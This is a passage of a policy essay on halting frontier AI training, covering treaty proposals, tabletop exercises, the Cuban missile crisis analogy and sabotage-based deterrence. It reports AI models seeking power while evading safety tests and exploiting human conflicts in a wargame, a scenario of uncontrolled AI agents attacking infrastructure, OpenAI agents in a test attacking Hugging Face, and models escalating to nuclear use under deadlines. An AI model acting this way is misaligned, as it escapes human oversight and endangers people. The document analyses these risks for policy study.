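Preparation also appeals to people who doubt that a slowdown is wise. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh its harms. They still want the government to develop verification technology, because their preferred form of pacing would be impossible without preparation. They favour only measures that have little downside if the danger never appears and that officials are unlikely to misuse. Misuse is a concern because a government that can stop training quickly might do so as hastily as the Commerce Department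 used export controls against Fable 5.

### Could the United States begin alone?

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The hardwired plan also requires both countries to take part for the full ten years, though Holliday thinks an American pause might make China interested in joining.

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, is more optimistic about the United States acting alone. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The analysis concludes that the United States might not need an agreement to regulate its own companies. This conclusion applies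 to limits on training inputs and delays to releases. If the United States halted training completely, China could still close the gap on its own, although doing so might take longer than six months.

A temporary domestic pause could be in place while negotiations begin. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for outside customers, which would leave none for training. The rule is simple because officials wouldn't have to decide which training was safe. Companies would also keep earning revenue. The group regards this as a stopgap until there are rules for resuming training.

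### Force and concentrated power

The draft's most alarming provision calls for governments not to retaliate when another country attacks a data centre to enforce the agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that governments already use force against dangerous weapons programmes, and that clear rules would deter cheating and limit abuse. Their examples of such force include the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998.

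In both cases the attackers were much stronger than their target, so the examples don't show that the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, could bomb each other's data centres without starting a war. Each could also veto any Council resolution condemning its own attack. The threat of force is therefore most credible against other countries, but it may fail even against them. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

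The agreement would also give governments new power over their own citizens. An authoritarian government could misuse central control of chips and lists of AI researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it. This argument is persuasive if one expects superintelligence soon, but less so if one thinks ordinary regulation could prevent such concentration of power without tracking researchers.

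A halt could also protect the companies that are ahead when it begins, because a new company couldn't train a better model to compete with them. Eichengreen et al. warn that frontier developers might become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

### What would the world give up, and when would the halt end?

The plans preserve most current uses of AI. The MIRI draft permits current models and many specialised systems, and the technical body can allow exceptions to the training limit for uses such as medicine. The hardwired plan would let scientists use training chips openly at internationally supervised sites. But people would still lose whatever a more capable general model might have contributed to medicine or science, and that loss would grow each year.

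Scher and colleagues respond that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the sacrifice. But the benefit of a halt depends on how much of that risk it removes. Even a reduction from 10 per cent to 9 would be an enormous gain if the loss is human extinction. A reader who thinks the original risk is far below 10 per cent, or that secret projects would continue anyway, could reasonably decide that decades of delay are too great a sacrifice.

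The halt might also outlast its justification. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a multi-year record of success and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want controls against misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. The treaty's articles don't contain these conditions, and nobody has specified a test for when they are met. Either Council member could also keep the restrictions in place by refusing to amend them. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment will be, so governments should prepare for a long halt, even if leaders later decide that a shorter one is acceptable.

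Ending the halt could be dangerous too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that compute left unused during an agreement could cause very fast AI progress when the agreement ends. The MIRI draft lets the Council limit annual chip production, and the hardwired plan would phase out training chips. Either measure could reduce the number of chips available for a sudden race.

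*Risk Ceilings* uses a mathematical model and gets a more favourable result for an early pause. While a developer waits, people remain exposed to the risks of its existing AI system, but the growing supply of compute lets it catch up faster afterwards and spend less time in the later, more dangerous stages. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the modelled risk and later reduces it by 0.201. A pause that starts after month 12.8 increases risk overall, because the system in use by then is more dangerous. The model assumes that the risk from each advance rises only in proportion to its speed. If risk rises faster than that, a rapid catch-up could cancel the benefit of pausing early, as the AI Futures Project fears.

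## Exercises in which people play leaders deciding whether to stop

No president has yet ordered a country's AI companies to stop training, so researchers have studied the decision through tabletop exercises. People play presidents, officials and chief executives, hear about an invented crisis and decide what to do. A facilitator or a prepared script determines what happens next.

### Intelligence Rising

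The board game Intelligence Rising is about the race to build powerful AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that typically four teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, or about three in the abbreviated version.

In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. The facilitators saw all players try to accumulate researchers, compute and data. American companies often clashed with American leaders over using AI in autonomous weapons, but they reached agreements over policy or resources. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and the situation became less stable.

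If a team pauses in such a game, the others keep collecting what they need to overtake it. This is the same problem as in the two-developer game described earlier, and several hours of face-to-face negotiation did not solve it. The finding about chips is less relevant to a treaty, because a sudden disruption resembles a blockade or an export ban. Under an agreed limit, both sides would know what was coming and could check it.

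These patterns are based on facilitators' experience, so they don't reliably indicate how often players slowed down. Facilitators may also remember the dramatic games best.

### The AI Futures Project's game

The AI Futures Project runs an exercise about the last months before superintelligence. Players represent the American executive, China, the frontier companies, the AI safety community and Europe. Another player controls the AI models, whose goals come from a set that includes aligned and misaligned ones. A game can last more than six hours.

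One person who played two versions of the exercise described opposite endings. In the first, the American executive was more competent and more worried about AI than the player expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and people kept control easily. In the second, China had the worried and competent government, while the other players behaved roughly as expected of their real counterparts. There was no lasting pause, and the AI models won easily.

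The player attributed the difference to what each government could offer. If talks failed, the United States could expect to win the race, though at some risk of losing control of its own models. China would therefore accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China proposed the deal, it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unworried. It could not even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support it, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. It also had little time, since the game began about nine months before superintelligence. One organiser thought China might have done better by pressing for a deal earlier and more boldly.

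Two games can't show how often leaders would pause, and in the first one the designers largely determined the outcome by making the American executive so worried. The project also publicly advocates a temporary pause by the United States and China, Semafor reports, so it has a stake in the result. But the explanation is plausible even without the game. A country that is behind can't bring about a pause just by wanting one, so much depends on whether whoever is ahead becomes worried in time.

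Several events in the second game bear on how a stop might fail:

- American companies' safety tests missed the danger, because they looked mainly for flagrant misconduct and the AI models sought power without it. A trigger based on those tests would never have gone off.
- During a power struggle at one company, what mattered was who physically controlled the computers and wrote the models' standing instructions. A chief executive with the formal authority to stop a run might not have been able to use it.
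- Missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's compute. Taiwan's chip factories then became more important, because each month's output was a larger share of what remained. If monthly output had been 2 per cent of the world's stock, for example, destroying half the stock would have raised it to 4 per cent. Attacking data centres to enforce a halt could therefore move the conflict to the factories.

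### The committee vote in "AI 2027"

The project's best-known work, "AI 2027", is a written scenario with no players. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025) describes it as an interactive narrative with branching outcomes. The story branches when a small committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using a model that is helping to build its successor.

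Researchers at the fictional company suspect that the model is misaligned, but their evidence, which comes partly from tools designed to detect lies in the model's internal workings, is inconclusive. A Chinese rival is only about two months behind. In one ending, the committee votes to continue, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it votes to slow down, the company builds models that people can understand better, and humanity survives, though a small group ends up with enormous power.

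The writers chose both votes and their consequences, so the scenario is not evidence of what a real committee would do or what would follow. It is useful because it makes the choice specific. The members have to act on a disputed test with a competitor close behind, and some of them work for the company that would lose by stopping. A policy that required a pause only after proof of danger would let this committee continue.

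### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND runs shorter exercises modelled on meetings of the committee of cabinet-level officials that advises the president on national security. Ten to 16 people play the committee's members for two hours, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. In each of two turns, an expert briefs the players on intelligence and public reports, and they ask questions, discuss options and recommend a response. Because they only advise the president, no player has to order the response.

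Girven, a RAND researcher, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at every intellectual task.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise with 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

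All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the agents might have infected, but they doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk, how to get the companies that owned them to cooperate, or how much harm the shutdown would do. The decision was about infected machines, not training, but a president who wanted to stop training quickly would also depend on private companies and need to know where the relevant machines were.

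The players' advice also depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could hardly prepare for conflict with China while seeking its help. The real attack on Hugging Face produced a milder version of this problem, since OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were involved until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

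Uncertainty about further attacks made the players favour more aggressive and disruptive preventive measures, which fits the laboratory finding that people under pressure give more weight to bad news. But in every run, at least some players wanted a plan for continuing AI research during the crisis, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. A visible disaster may therefore create pressure to keep training as well as to stop.

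A second scenario came closer to a decision about the pace of development. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs that begin with news of a $200 billion Chinese programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support.

Players often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, which would speed up American development. Those who played down the threat to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate their own country's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. Both groups had received the same briefing, so they differed largely in how dangerous they thought AGI would be and how much they thought the first country to build it would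 gain, neither of which the briefing could settle.

Players who expected a large gain from being first also wanted the government to bypass its usual procedures, so urgency can lead to a hasty acceleration as easily as a hasty stop. The designers' choice of crisis probably mattered too, because players are drawn to think about winning when the story opens with a rival's programme and about containment when it opens with deaths in Los Angeles.

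RAND has since run exercises about a different danger and with other governments. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants about a virus designed with AI. The measures drawn from the discussions include monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities and detecting outbreaks earlier. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of exercise in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members each time. Officials like these would have to enforce an international halt in their own countries.

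### Deadlines and advice from AI

Leaders deciding whether to stop training may ask an AI model what to do. The person who played both AI Futures games concluded that, once AI passed a certain level of capability, everyone with strategic influence would have AI advisers. In the game, the AI models used conflicts between people to advance their own goals, though the player was unsure whether real AI models would be as persuasive.

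A deadline may change the advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides declared what they intended to do and then, without seeing the other's choice, chose an action that could differ from what they had declared. Claude Sonnet 4 beat the other models in every game without a deadline but won only a third of its games with one. GPT-5.2 won no games without a deadline and 75 per cent with one. One model that seemed passive without a deadline became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline was near and it was about to lose.

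A government that had tested a model on problems without a deadline could therefore be badly surprised by its advice in an emergency. The models could also have accommodated the other side or withdrawn, but none ever did, even under acute pressure; at most, they reduced the level of violence.

These results apply only loosely to a pause. The models played leaders in a contest that one side would win, whereas two developers can both gain by stopping. Each model played only a dozen games against the others, and newer models have replaced all three. Still, any model that a leader might consult is worth testing for the same dependence on deadlines.

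*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, compared models with people directly. The researchers had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, respond to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and had three OpenAI models simulate teams facing the same crisis. GPT-4o's rate of choosing an action was close to the experts' for only nine of the 21 possible actions, compared with 16 for the older GPT-3.5.

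The simulated discussions were less realistic than the choices. The advisers maintained a "farcical harmony", and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A president who asked such a model to simulate a debate about stopping would have heard very little disagreement. Current models may do better, but the leader would need to check before relying on one.

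### How much the games can show

Even a unanimous result would be weak evidence of how likely a real stop is. If four independent groups played a scenario and each had only a 47 per cent chance of recommending a halt to training, all four would still recommend it about one time in 20. RAND's 52 runs averaged about six per scenario, not many more than four.

Running more games would not make the players typical. RAND looked for officials who had worked on AI policy or shown an interest in it, and one of the four Robot Insurgency groups had only one current or former official among its 12 players. People who spend a day playing the role of an AI company may be unusually worried about AI or interested in it.

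The people who design and run these exercises also decide which actions succeed. A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* who had played the AI Futures game wished that the outcomes did not depend on a game master's quick, improvised rulings. A game master who believes that inspectors can verify a pause will probably let it hold, while a sceptic running the same game could let somebody cheat successfully.

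The main weakness of these exercises is that players face no real consequences. When Amodei let his safety team delay Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he had rivals and investors to worry about, whereas someone playing him can stop training without losing anything. This probably makes stopping look easier than it is, although players can also risk millions of imaginary lives when a real president might not.

Exercises are much better at finding gaps in preparation. If even one group of experienced officials cannot work out how to shut something down, there is a real problem, however unusual the group's members are. All four groups in the Robot Insurgency runs had this difficulty, and the improvised order against Fable 5 and OpenAI's slow search for copies of its own research models later confirmed it. Players also disagreed about who should do what, and were unsure whether the government should be able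 to analyse a rogue model itself or should rely on AI companies, which employ most of the experts.

Researchers could learn more by changing one condition at a time. Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied what they told their human teams, whose responses changed with whether China wanted to escalate or preserve the status quo, but not with the accuracy of an AI weapon or the training of its crew. Smith and colleagues plan to rerun their scenario with some of the missing capabilities supplied, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. Researchers could test what prevents a halt in the same way, for example by telling half the groups that the president has the legal power to stop training runs and the other half that no such power exists. If both halves recommended stopping equally often, a law creating that power would probably change leaders' minds less than its supporters hope.

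## The Cuban missile crisis compared with a decision to stop training

When President Kennedy and his advisers met in October 1962 to discuss Soviet missiles in Cuba, they feared a real nuclear war, unlike players in an exercise. Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings, and Payne puts the recordings at 43 hours and 260,000 words. They make this the best-documented crisis between states, which makes it useful for judging how a decision to stop training would differ.

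### From an air strike to a settlement

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. Kennedy saw the evidence on the morning of 16 October and wanted to attack. The Harvard Crimson (1983) quotes him from that day's recordings: "We're going to take out these missiles." Graham Allison, a leading scholar of the crisis, told the newspaper he was struck by how quickly Kennedy had decided that only military action would work.

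By the evening they were mainly discussing the size of the attack. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, estimated that hitting the missiles alone would take at least 50 to 100 sorties (flights by single aircraft), according to University of Virginia Press' transcript of the recording, *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. The military chiefs also wanted to destroy Cuba's aircraft and air defences, which might take 700 to 1,000 sorties a day for five days. They preferred doing nothing to a small strike, because Cuban aircraft that survived it could bomb Florida. Their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, admitted that even the large attack would never destroy everything.

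McNamara kept asking what would happen next. He said he did not know "what kind of a world we live in" after the first hundred sorties, and he wanted the State and Defense departments to write down that night the likely consequences of each option. He also described a course between diplomacy and attack, which was to blockade Cuba against further offensive weapons. He said this had major defects, including that it could not remove the missiles already there.

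Even a recording leaves some doubt about how firmly Kennedy favoured a strike, because its transcripts differ. In the University of Virginia Press transcript, he states that the first option is to take the missiles out. In the State Department's version, which the JFK Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba* reproduces, he asks whether his advisers would suggest doing that.

Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days, continuing his public engagements while his advisers argued. Opinion moved towards the blockade, which would give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a chance to turn his ships round and still let Kennedy attack if he refused. JFK: The Last Speech's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026) records that by 20 October one adviser thought the United States would have to offer something in a bargain, possibly the withdrawal of its own missiles from Turkey and Italy. He also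 thought it too risky to threaten an air attack by ultimatum.

Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. It took effect two days later, and Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back. On 26 October Khrushchev privately offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey, and Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's permission. Kennedy did not retaliate. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would make the promise and, in secret, that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within months. Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

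### The warnings that Kennedy regretted

Kennedy had limited his choices before he saw photographs of the missiles. On 4 September the White House had warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if offensive weapons appeared in Cuba. Nine days later, according to University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*, he said the country would do "whatever must be done" to protect its security. Congressional elections were approaching, and Republicans were accusing him of weakness over Cuba. Hardly anyone in his administration except John McCone, the director of central intelligence, expected Khrushchev to send such missiles, so it seemed unlikely that Kennedy would have to act on his promise.

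Once the missiles were in Cuba, Kennedy told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." The military chiefs thought the missiles changed the strategic balance substantially, but McNamara's own answer was "Not at all", and Kennedy remarked that the Soviets could already blow up the United States. But Kennedy had said he would not allow the missiles and believed that doing nothing would now increase the danger, so he was preparing to risk a war partly to keep his word.

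Kennedy's warnings tied his hands, to use Fearon's term, but they probably came too late to deter Khrushchev. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, pointed out that Moscow had probably decided to send the missiles before Kennedy spoke. Schelling had warned of such crossed commitments, in which each side commits itself before learning that the other has.

A president could make the same mistake with AI by announcing that the United States would never allow a foreign model to pass some test. If a rival had already started training that model, the warning would not prevent it, and the president might have to confront the rival over a test that experts no longer thought important.

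Kennedy had promised to act without saying how, so either a blockade or bombing could satisfy the promise. The developers' phrase "may consider" pausing, by contrast, leaves open whether they will act at all. A developer could follow Kennedy's example by promising to respond to a particular finding within a week and choosing later between a delay, a pause and a cancelled release.

### Time and dissent

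The political scientist Ole Holsti compared the 1962 crisis with the weeks before the First World War in *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972). He analysed documents that European leaders wrote in the summer of 1914 and found that they wrote more about the shortage of time as war approached. They also came to see their own alternatives as few and their enemies' as many, so each government expected somebody else to concede. Their military plans made this worse, because a country that mobilised its army late might lose.

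Kennedy's government had more time than the leaders of 1914 and used it to look for alternatives. In an earlier study, Holsti, Richard Brody and Robert North had found that both sides in 1962 judged each other's actions fairly accurately and responded in proportion, whereas Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1914 overestimated their opponents' hostility. But two crises are too few to show that time made the difference. The leaders of 1962 also knew what nuclear weapons would do to their cities, which gave them a powerful reason for caution however much time they had.

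The psychologist Irving Janis gave more credit to how Kennedy's advisers worked as a group. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he described how members of a close group may suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. He blamed this for the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, which Kennedy had approved with many of the same advisers. By October 1962, Janis argued, Kennedy had learned to protect disagreement. He stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely, brought in outside experts and had separate subgroups develop competing plans.

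Later research has weakened this explanation. In 1998, Roderick Kramer used records that Janis had not seen to argue that political calculation explained Kennedy's decision on the Bay of Pigs better than groupthink did. Janis's account of the missile crisis also relied partly on participants' memoirs. In *Thirteen Days* (1969), Robert Kennedy recalled that when the others favoured an air strike, he passed his brother a note comparing it to the planning of Pearl Harbor. On the recording of the first evening, he also asks whether they should "just get into it, and get it over with", and whether they could stage an incident as a pretext for war. The historian Sheldon Stern, writing for History News Network, says the recordings prove that the memoir is not a reliable account of the meetings.

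On 27 October most of the advisers opposed trading away the missiles in Turkey. Kennedy favoured it, and he told only a few of them about the secret assurance. The settlement therefore depended heavily on his willingness to disagree with his own committee. OpenAI's dissenting reports may improve the arguments about a training run, but they won't help much if the executive who reads them is determined to continue.

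### How a training run differs

Kennedy could try to guess what Khrushchev wanted and give him part of it. The blockade was useful mainly because it gave Khrushchev time to reconsider. A leader who stops a training run may be worried about a rival developer, a foreign government or the model itself, and only the first two can negotiate. If the danger is that the model will escape, a pause gives people time to study and contain it.

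In 1962, Kennedy's deadline depended on the work at the missile sites. Marshall Carter, the deputy director of central intelligence, told him that the sites could be fully operational within two weeks, though one missile might be ready much sooner. McNamara thought the United States would probably not dare to attack once the sites were operational, so Kennedy knew roughly when he would lose that option. An AI developer controls its own schedule, and Barnett argues that there is no clear point of no return because nobody knows what a model will be able to do before it has been trained. Leaders might therefore pass the last good moment to stop without noticing it.

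The photographs gave Kennedy better evidence than a disputed safety test would, but experts still had to interpret them. Bundy asked how anyone knew what a given Soviet missile could do. Carter replied that these matched missiles the Americans had watched in test firings, and that secret sources inside the Soviet Union confirmed the details. McNamara had spent part of the day trying to prove that they were not medium-range missiles, and failed. The photographs also did not settle the vital question of whether there were nuclear warheads in Cuba. Carter said there was "totally inadequate evidence" of them, but historians later learned that warheads had already arrived, along with short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion.

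The United States collected its own evidence of the missiles in Cuba and could send more aircraft the next day. When a model is in training, the developer holds the weights, runs most of the tests and decides who sees the results. An American president might therefore know less about a California company's model than Kennedy knew about the missile sites in Cuba. Embedded evaluators would narrow that gap, but the developer would still have to let them in.

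Kennedy also had direct command of the Navy, and the two days between his speech and the start of the blockade were enough to organise it. A president has no such command over a company, which is why Commerce officials had to improvise against Fable 5. A chief executive has more direct control over her own company's training run, but none over her rivals' runs.

Kennedy and Khrushchev could settle the missile crisis largely by themselves, without the agreement of Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro. Castro was furious about the outcome and refused to admit inspectors, so the Soviets instead uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships for American aircraft to count. A lasting stop to frontier training would need the cooperation of several American companies, their Chinese competitors and both governments, and any developer left out could continue training.

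A missile on a ship's deck was also no longer in Cuba, but a developer that hands over a model's weights may have kept a copy. Barnett points out that training normally involves copying the weights, since it spreads them across many chips and saves many checkpoints. Even a government that watched the whole run could not be certain that the developer hadn't extracted the weights from its own secure hardware.

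Kennedy could lift a blockade but not undo a bombing raid, so the blockade was the more cautious choice. A pause in training is similarly reversible, because engineers can restart from a checkpoint. It may even be safer than the blockade, since nobody has to confront a foreign ship. Continuing to train, however, may be impossible to reverse if it produces a dangerous model. Doing nothing carried a similar risk in 1962, because the missiles would become operational while Kennedy waited.

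The two cases differ most after the agreement. The Soviets removed their missiles and bombers within weeks, and the United States lifted the blockade on 20 November and removed its missiles from Turkey the following spring. After that, the United States gave up little by keeping its promise not to invade Cuba. A pause in training requires sacrifices every month, and the temptation to break it grows as chips and algorithms improve. A leader who treats a pause as the end of a crisis may therefore be unprepared for most of the work.

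The similarities are mainly in the early decisions. In 1962, as in arguments about AI, experts who had seen the same evidence disagreed about how much it mattered. Leaders had made public statements that were hard to take back, and they had to act before they understood what their opponents wanted. They also lacked full control of their own organisations. On 27 October, the day an American U-2 was lost over Cuba, another strayed into Soviet airspace. OpenAI's leaders also lacked full control in July 2026, when agents in a test attacked Hugging Face.

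### Are decisions about AI faster?

In some AI incidents, leaders will have less time to decide than Kennedy had, but in a normal training run they will not. Kennedy had six days before he announced a decision and another six before the settlement. A large pretraining run lasts weeks or months, and Anthropic had decided on its delay at least five weeks before Amodei announced it. A board debating whether to start a run can usually take several weeks, because it can set the start date.

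People responding to an incident have much less time than Kennedy's committee had. OpenAI now allows its staff 30 minutes to rule out a breach, and no committee could deliberate as Kennedy's did in that time. It doesn't need to, because a mistaken stop is easy to reverse.

Kennedy also faced two deadlines, one much shorter than the other. The missiles needed about two weeks to become fully operational, but the Soviets had designed them so that a crew could set one up and fire it in six hours. McNamara complained that he did not know whether they had six hours or two weeks, or how much of that time had already passed. The government dealt with the more immediate danger by strengthening air defences and preparing to strike at 24 hours' notice. These measures gave Kennedy more time to decide what to do.

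Developers and governments could separate urgent decisions from slower ones in the same way. Engineers on duty would stop a run at once if its containment failed, and leaders would then take days or weeks to decide whether to resume, change the training method or seek an agreement with rivals. The danger is that leaders rush the second decision because the first was urgent. A government that orders a year-long halt on the afternoon of a break-in will probably not have considered who must comply or how the halt should end.

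This could change if AI takes over AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections have this process taking months to years to produce superintelligence, but some people think it could take only days or weeks. In the faster case, leaders would have to finish deliberating about whether to allow the process before it began.

The missile crisis also led to faster communication between Washington and Moscow. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October had taken nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened that August. The "hotline" used teletype rather than telephone so that both sides would have an exact text to translate and consider. The new channel between Washington and Beijing could likewise help the two governments communicate quickly and precisely after an AI incident, but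 it would do little to verify a pause that had to last for years.

### When stopping a run becomes a crisis between states

A decision about training could become a crisis like that of 1962 if one country threatened to attack another's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would make such threats to stop a rival from gaining sole control of superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

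Their argument begins with Powell's commitment problem. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. It could promise never to use them, but Hendrycks and Khoja observe that such a promise from the United States would not reassure Russia. Rivals would therefore want to wreck the project while they still could. Frontier data centres are large, produce a lot of heat and are hard to bury, and most developers have weak security. If every state knows that its rivals can sabotage a bid for dominance, it may decide not to make one.

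*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how a state could escalate such attacks, beginning with cyberattacks, then corrupting a rival's model and, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip factories. It adds that the threat alone might lead countries to police their own developers. An American president might then order a company to stop a training run to avoid a Chinese attack. China's leaders would be in something like Kennedy's position, deciding whether to strike before the dangerous project was ready. The president would find it harder to stop the run once the threat was public, because stopping would look like surrender. Kennedy and Khrushchev dealt with that problem by keeping part of their bargain secret.

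Critics doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China buying chips for a cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it is racing to superintelligence. They might also miss a better algorithm, just as DeepSeek's success with modest computing power in January 2025 surprised senior American policymakers.

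Even fairly good intelligence could produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 projects are dangerous, and that spies identify 80 per cent of those but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless ones. They would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 70 per cent of attacks based on these alarms would hit harmless projects. These numbers are illustrative, but the same problem arises whenever dangerous projects are rare.

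Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line that would provoke sabotage if crossed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that developers approach this gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to act. Claude's part in building its own successors has grown gradually, which shows how hard it would be to see from abroad when the line had been crossed. MIRI also argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

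Sabotage might also just delay a determined state. MIRI notes that a developer can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier checkpoint. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. MIRI's analyst took part in several tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, and never saw AI development halt in them, even after missile strikes. A state might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI to frighten a rival enough, which would bring the two closer to war.

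Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, raise a problem with incentives. A state that gives up its project is certain to lose it, while a state that continues loses it only if the sabotage succeeds. If losing the project is the only penalty, the state might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a rival would also have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down. They do not think deterrence needs precise red lines, since American generals have deterred attacks on the power grid without defining what would provoke a response. They also argue that false alarms and sudden breakthroughs would cause conflict in any race to superintelligence, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make conflict less likely.

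MAIM's defenders are right that abandoning it would not remove a frightened government's reasons for attacking. But their comparison with the power grid is weak, because everyone can see when a grid fails, whereas governments may disagree about whether a rival has automated its research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that this form of deterrence works only if leaders on both sides already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who doesn't get the word. Kennedy reportedly made the same complaint about the U-2 that strayed into Soviet airspace.

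In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford also doubts that attacks would be easy to attribute or that the victim could reliably retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither attribution nor retaliation, because it depends on stopping projects early. That may be true of a single act of sabotage, but a government could still guess who was responsible and retaliate against the wrong country.

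Other RAND researchers propose reducing the incentive to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country whose industry could survive an attack would have less reason to strike first out of fear. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. The drawback for anyone who wants a pause is that data centres built to withstand sabotage would also be harder to shut down by force if an agreement failed.

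MIRI would instead move the red lines to advanced chip production and large concentrations of chips. Like the missile sites in Cuba, these are physical, relatively easy to watch, and appear well before the danger has fully developed. But governments would be confronting each other over facilities that also have peaceful uses, years before anyone could prove that a particular training run was dangerous.
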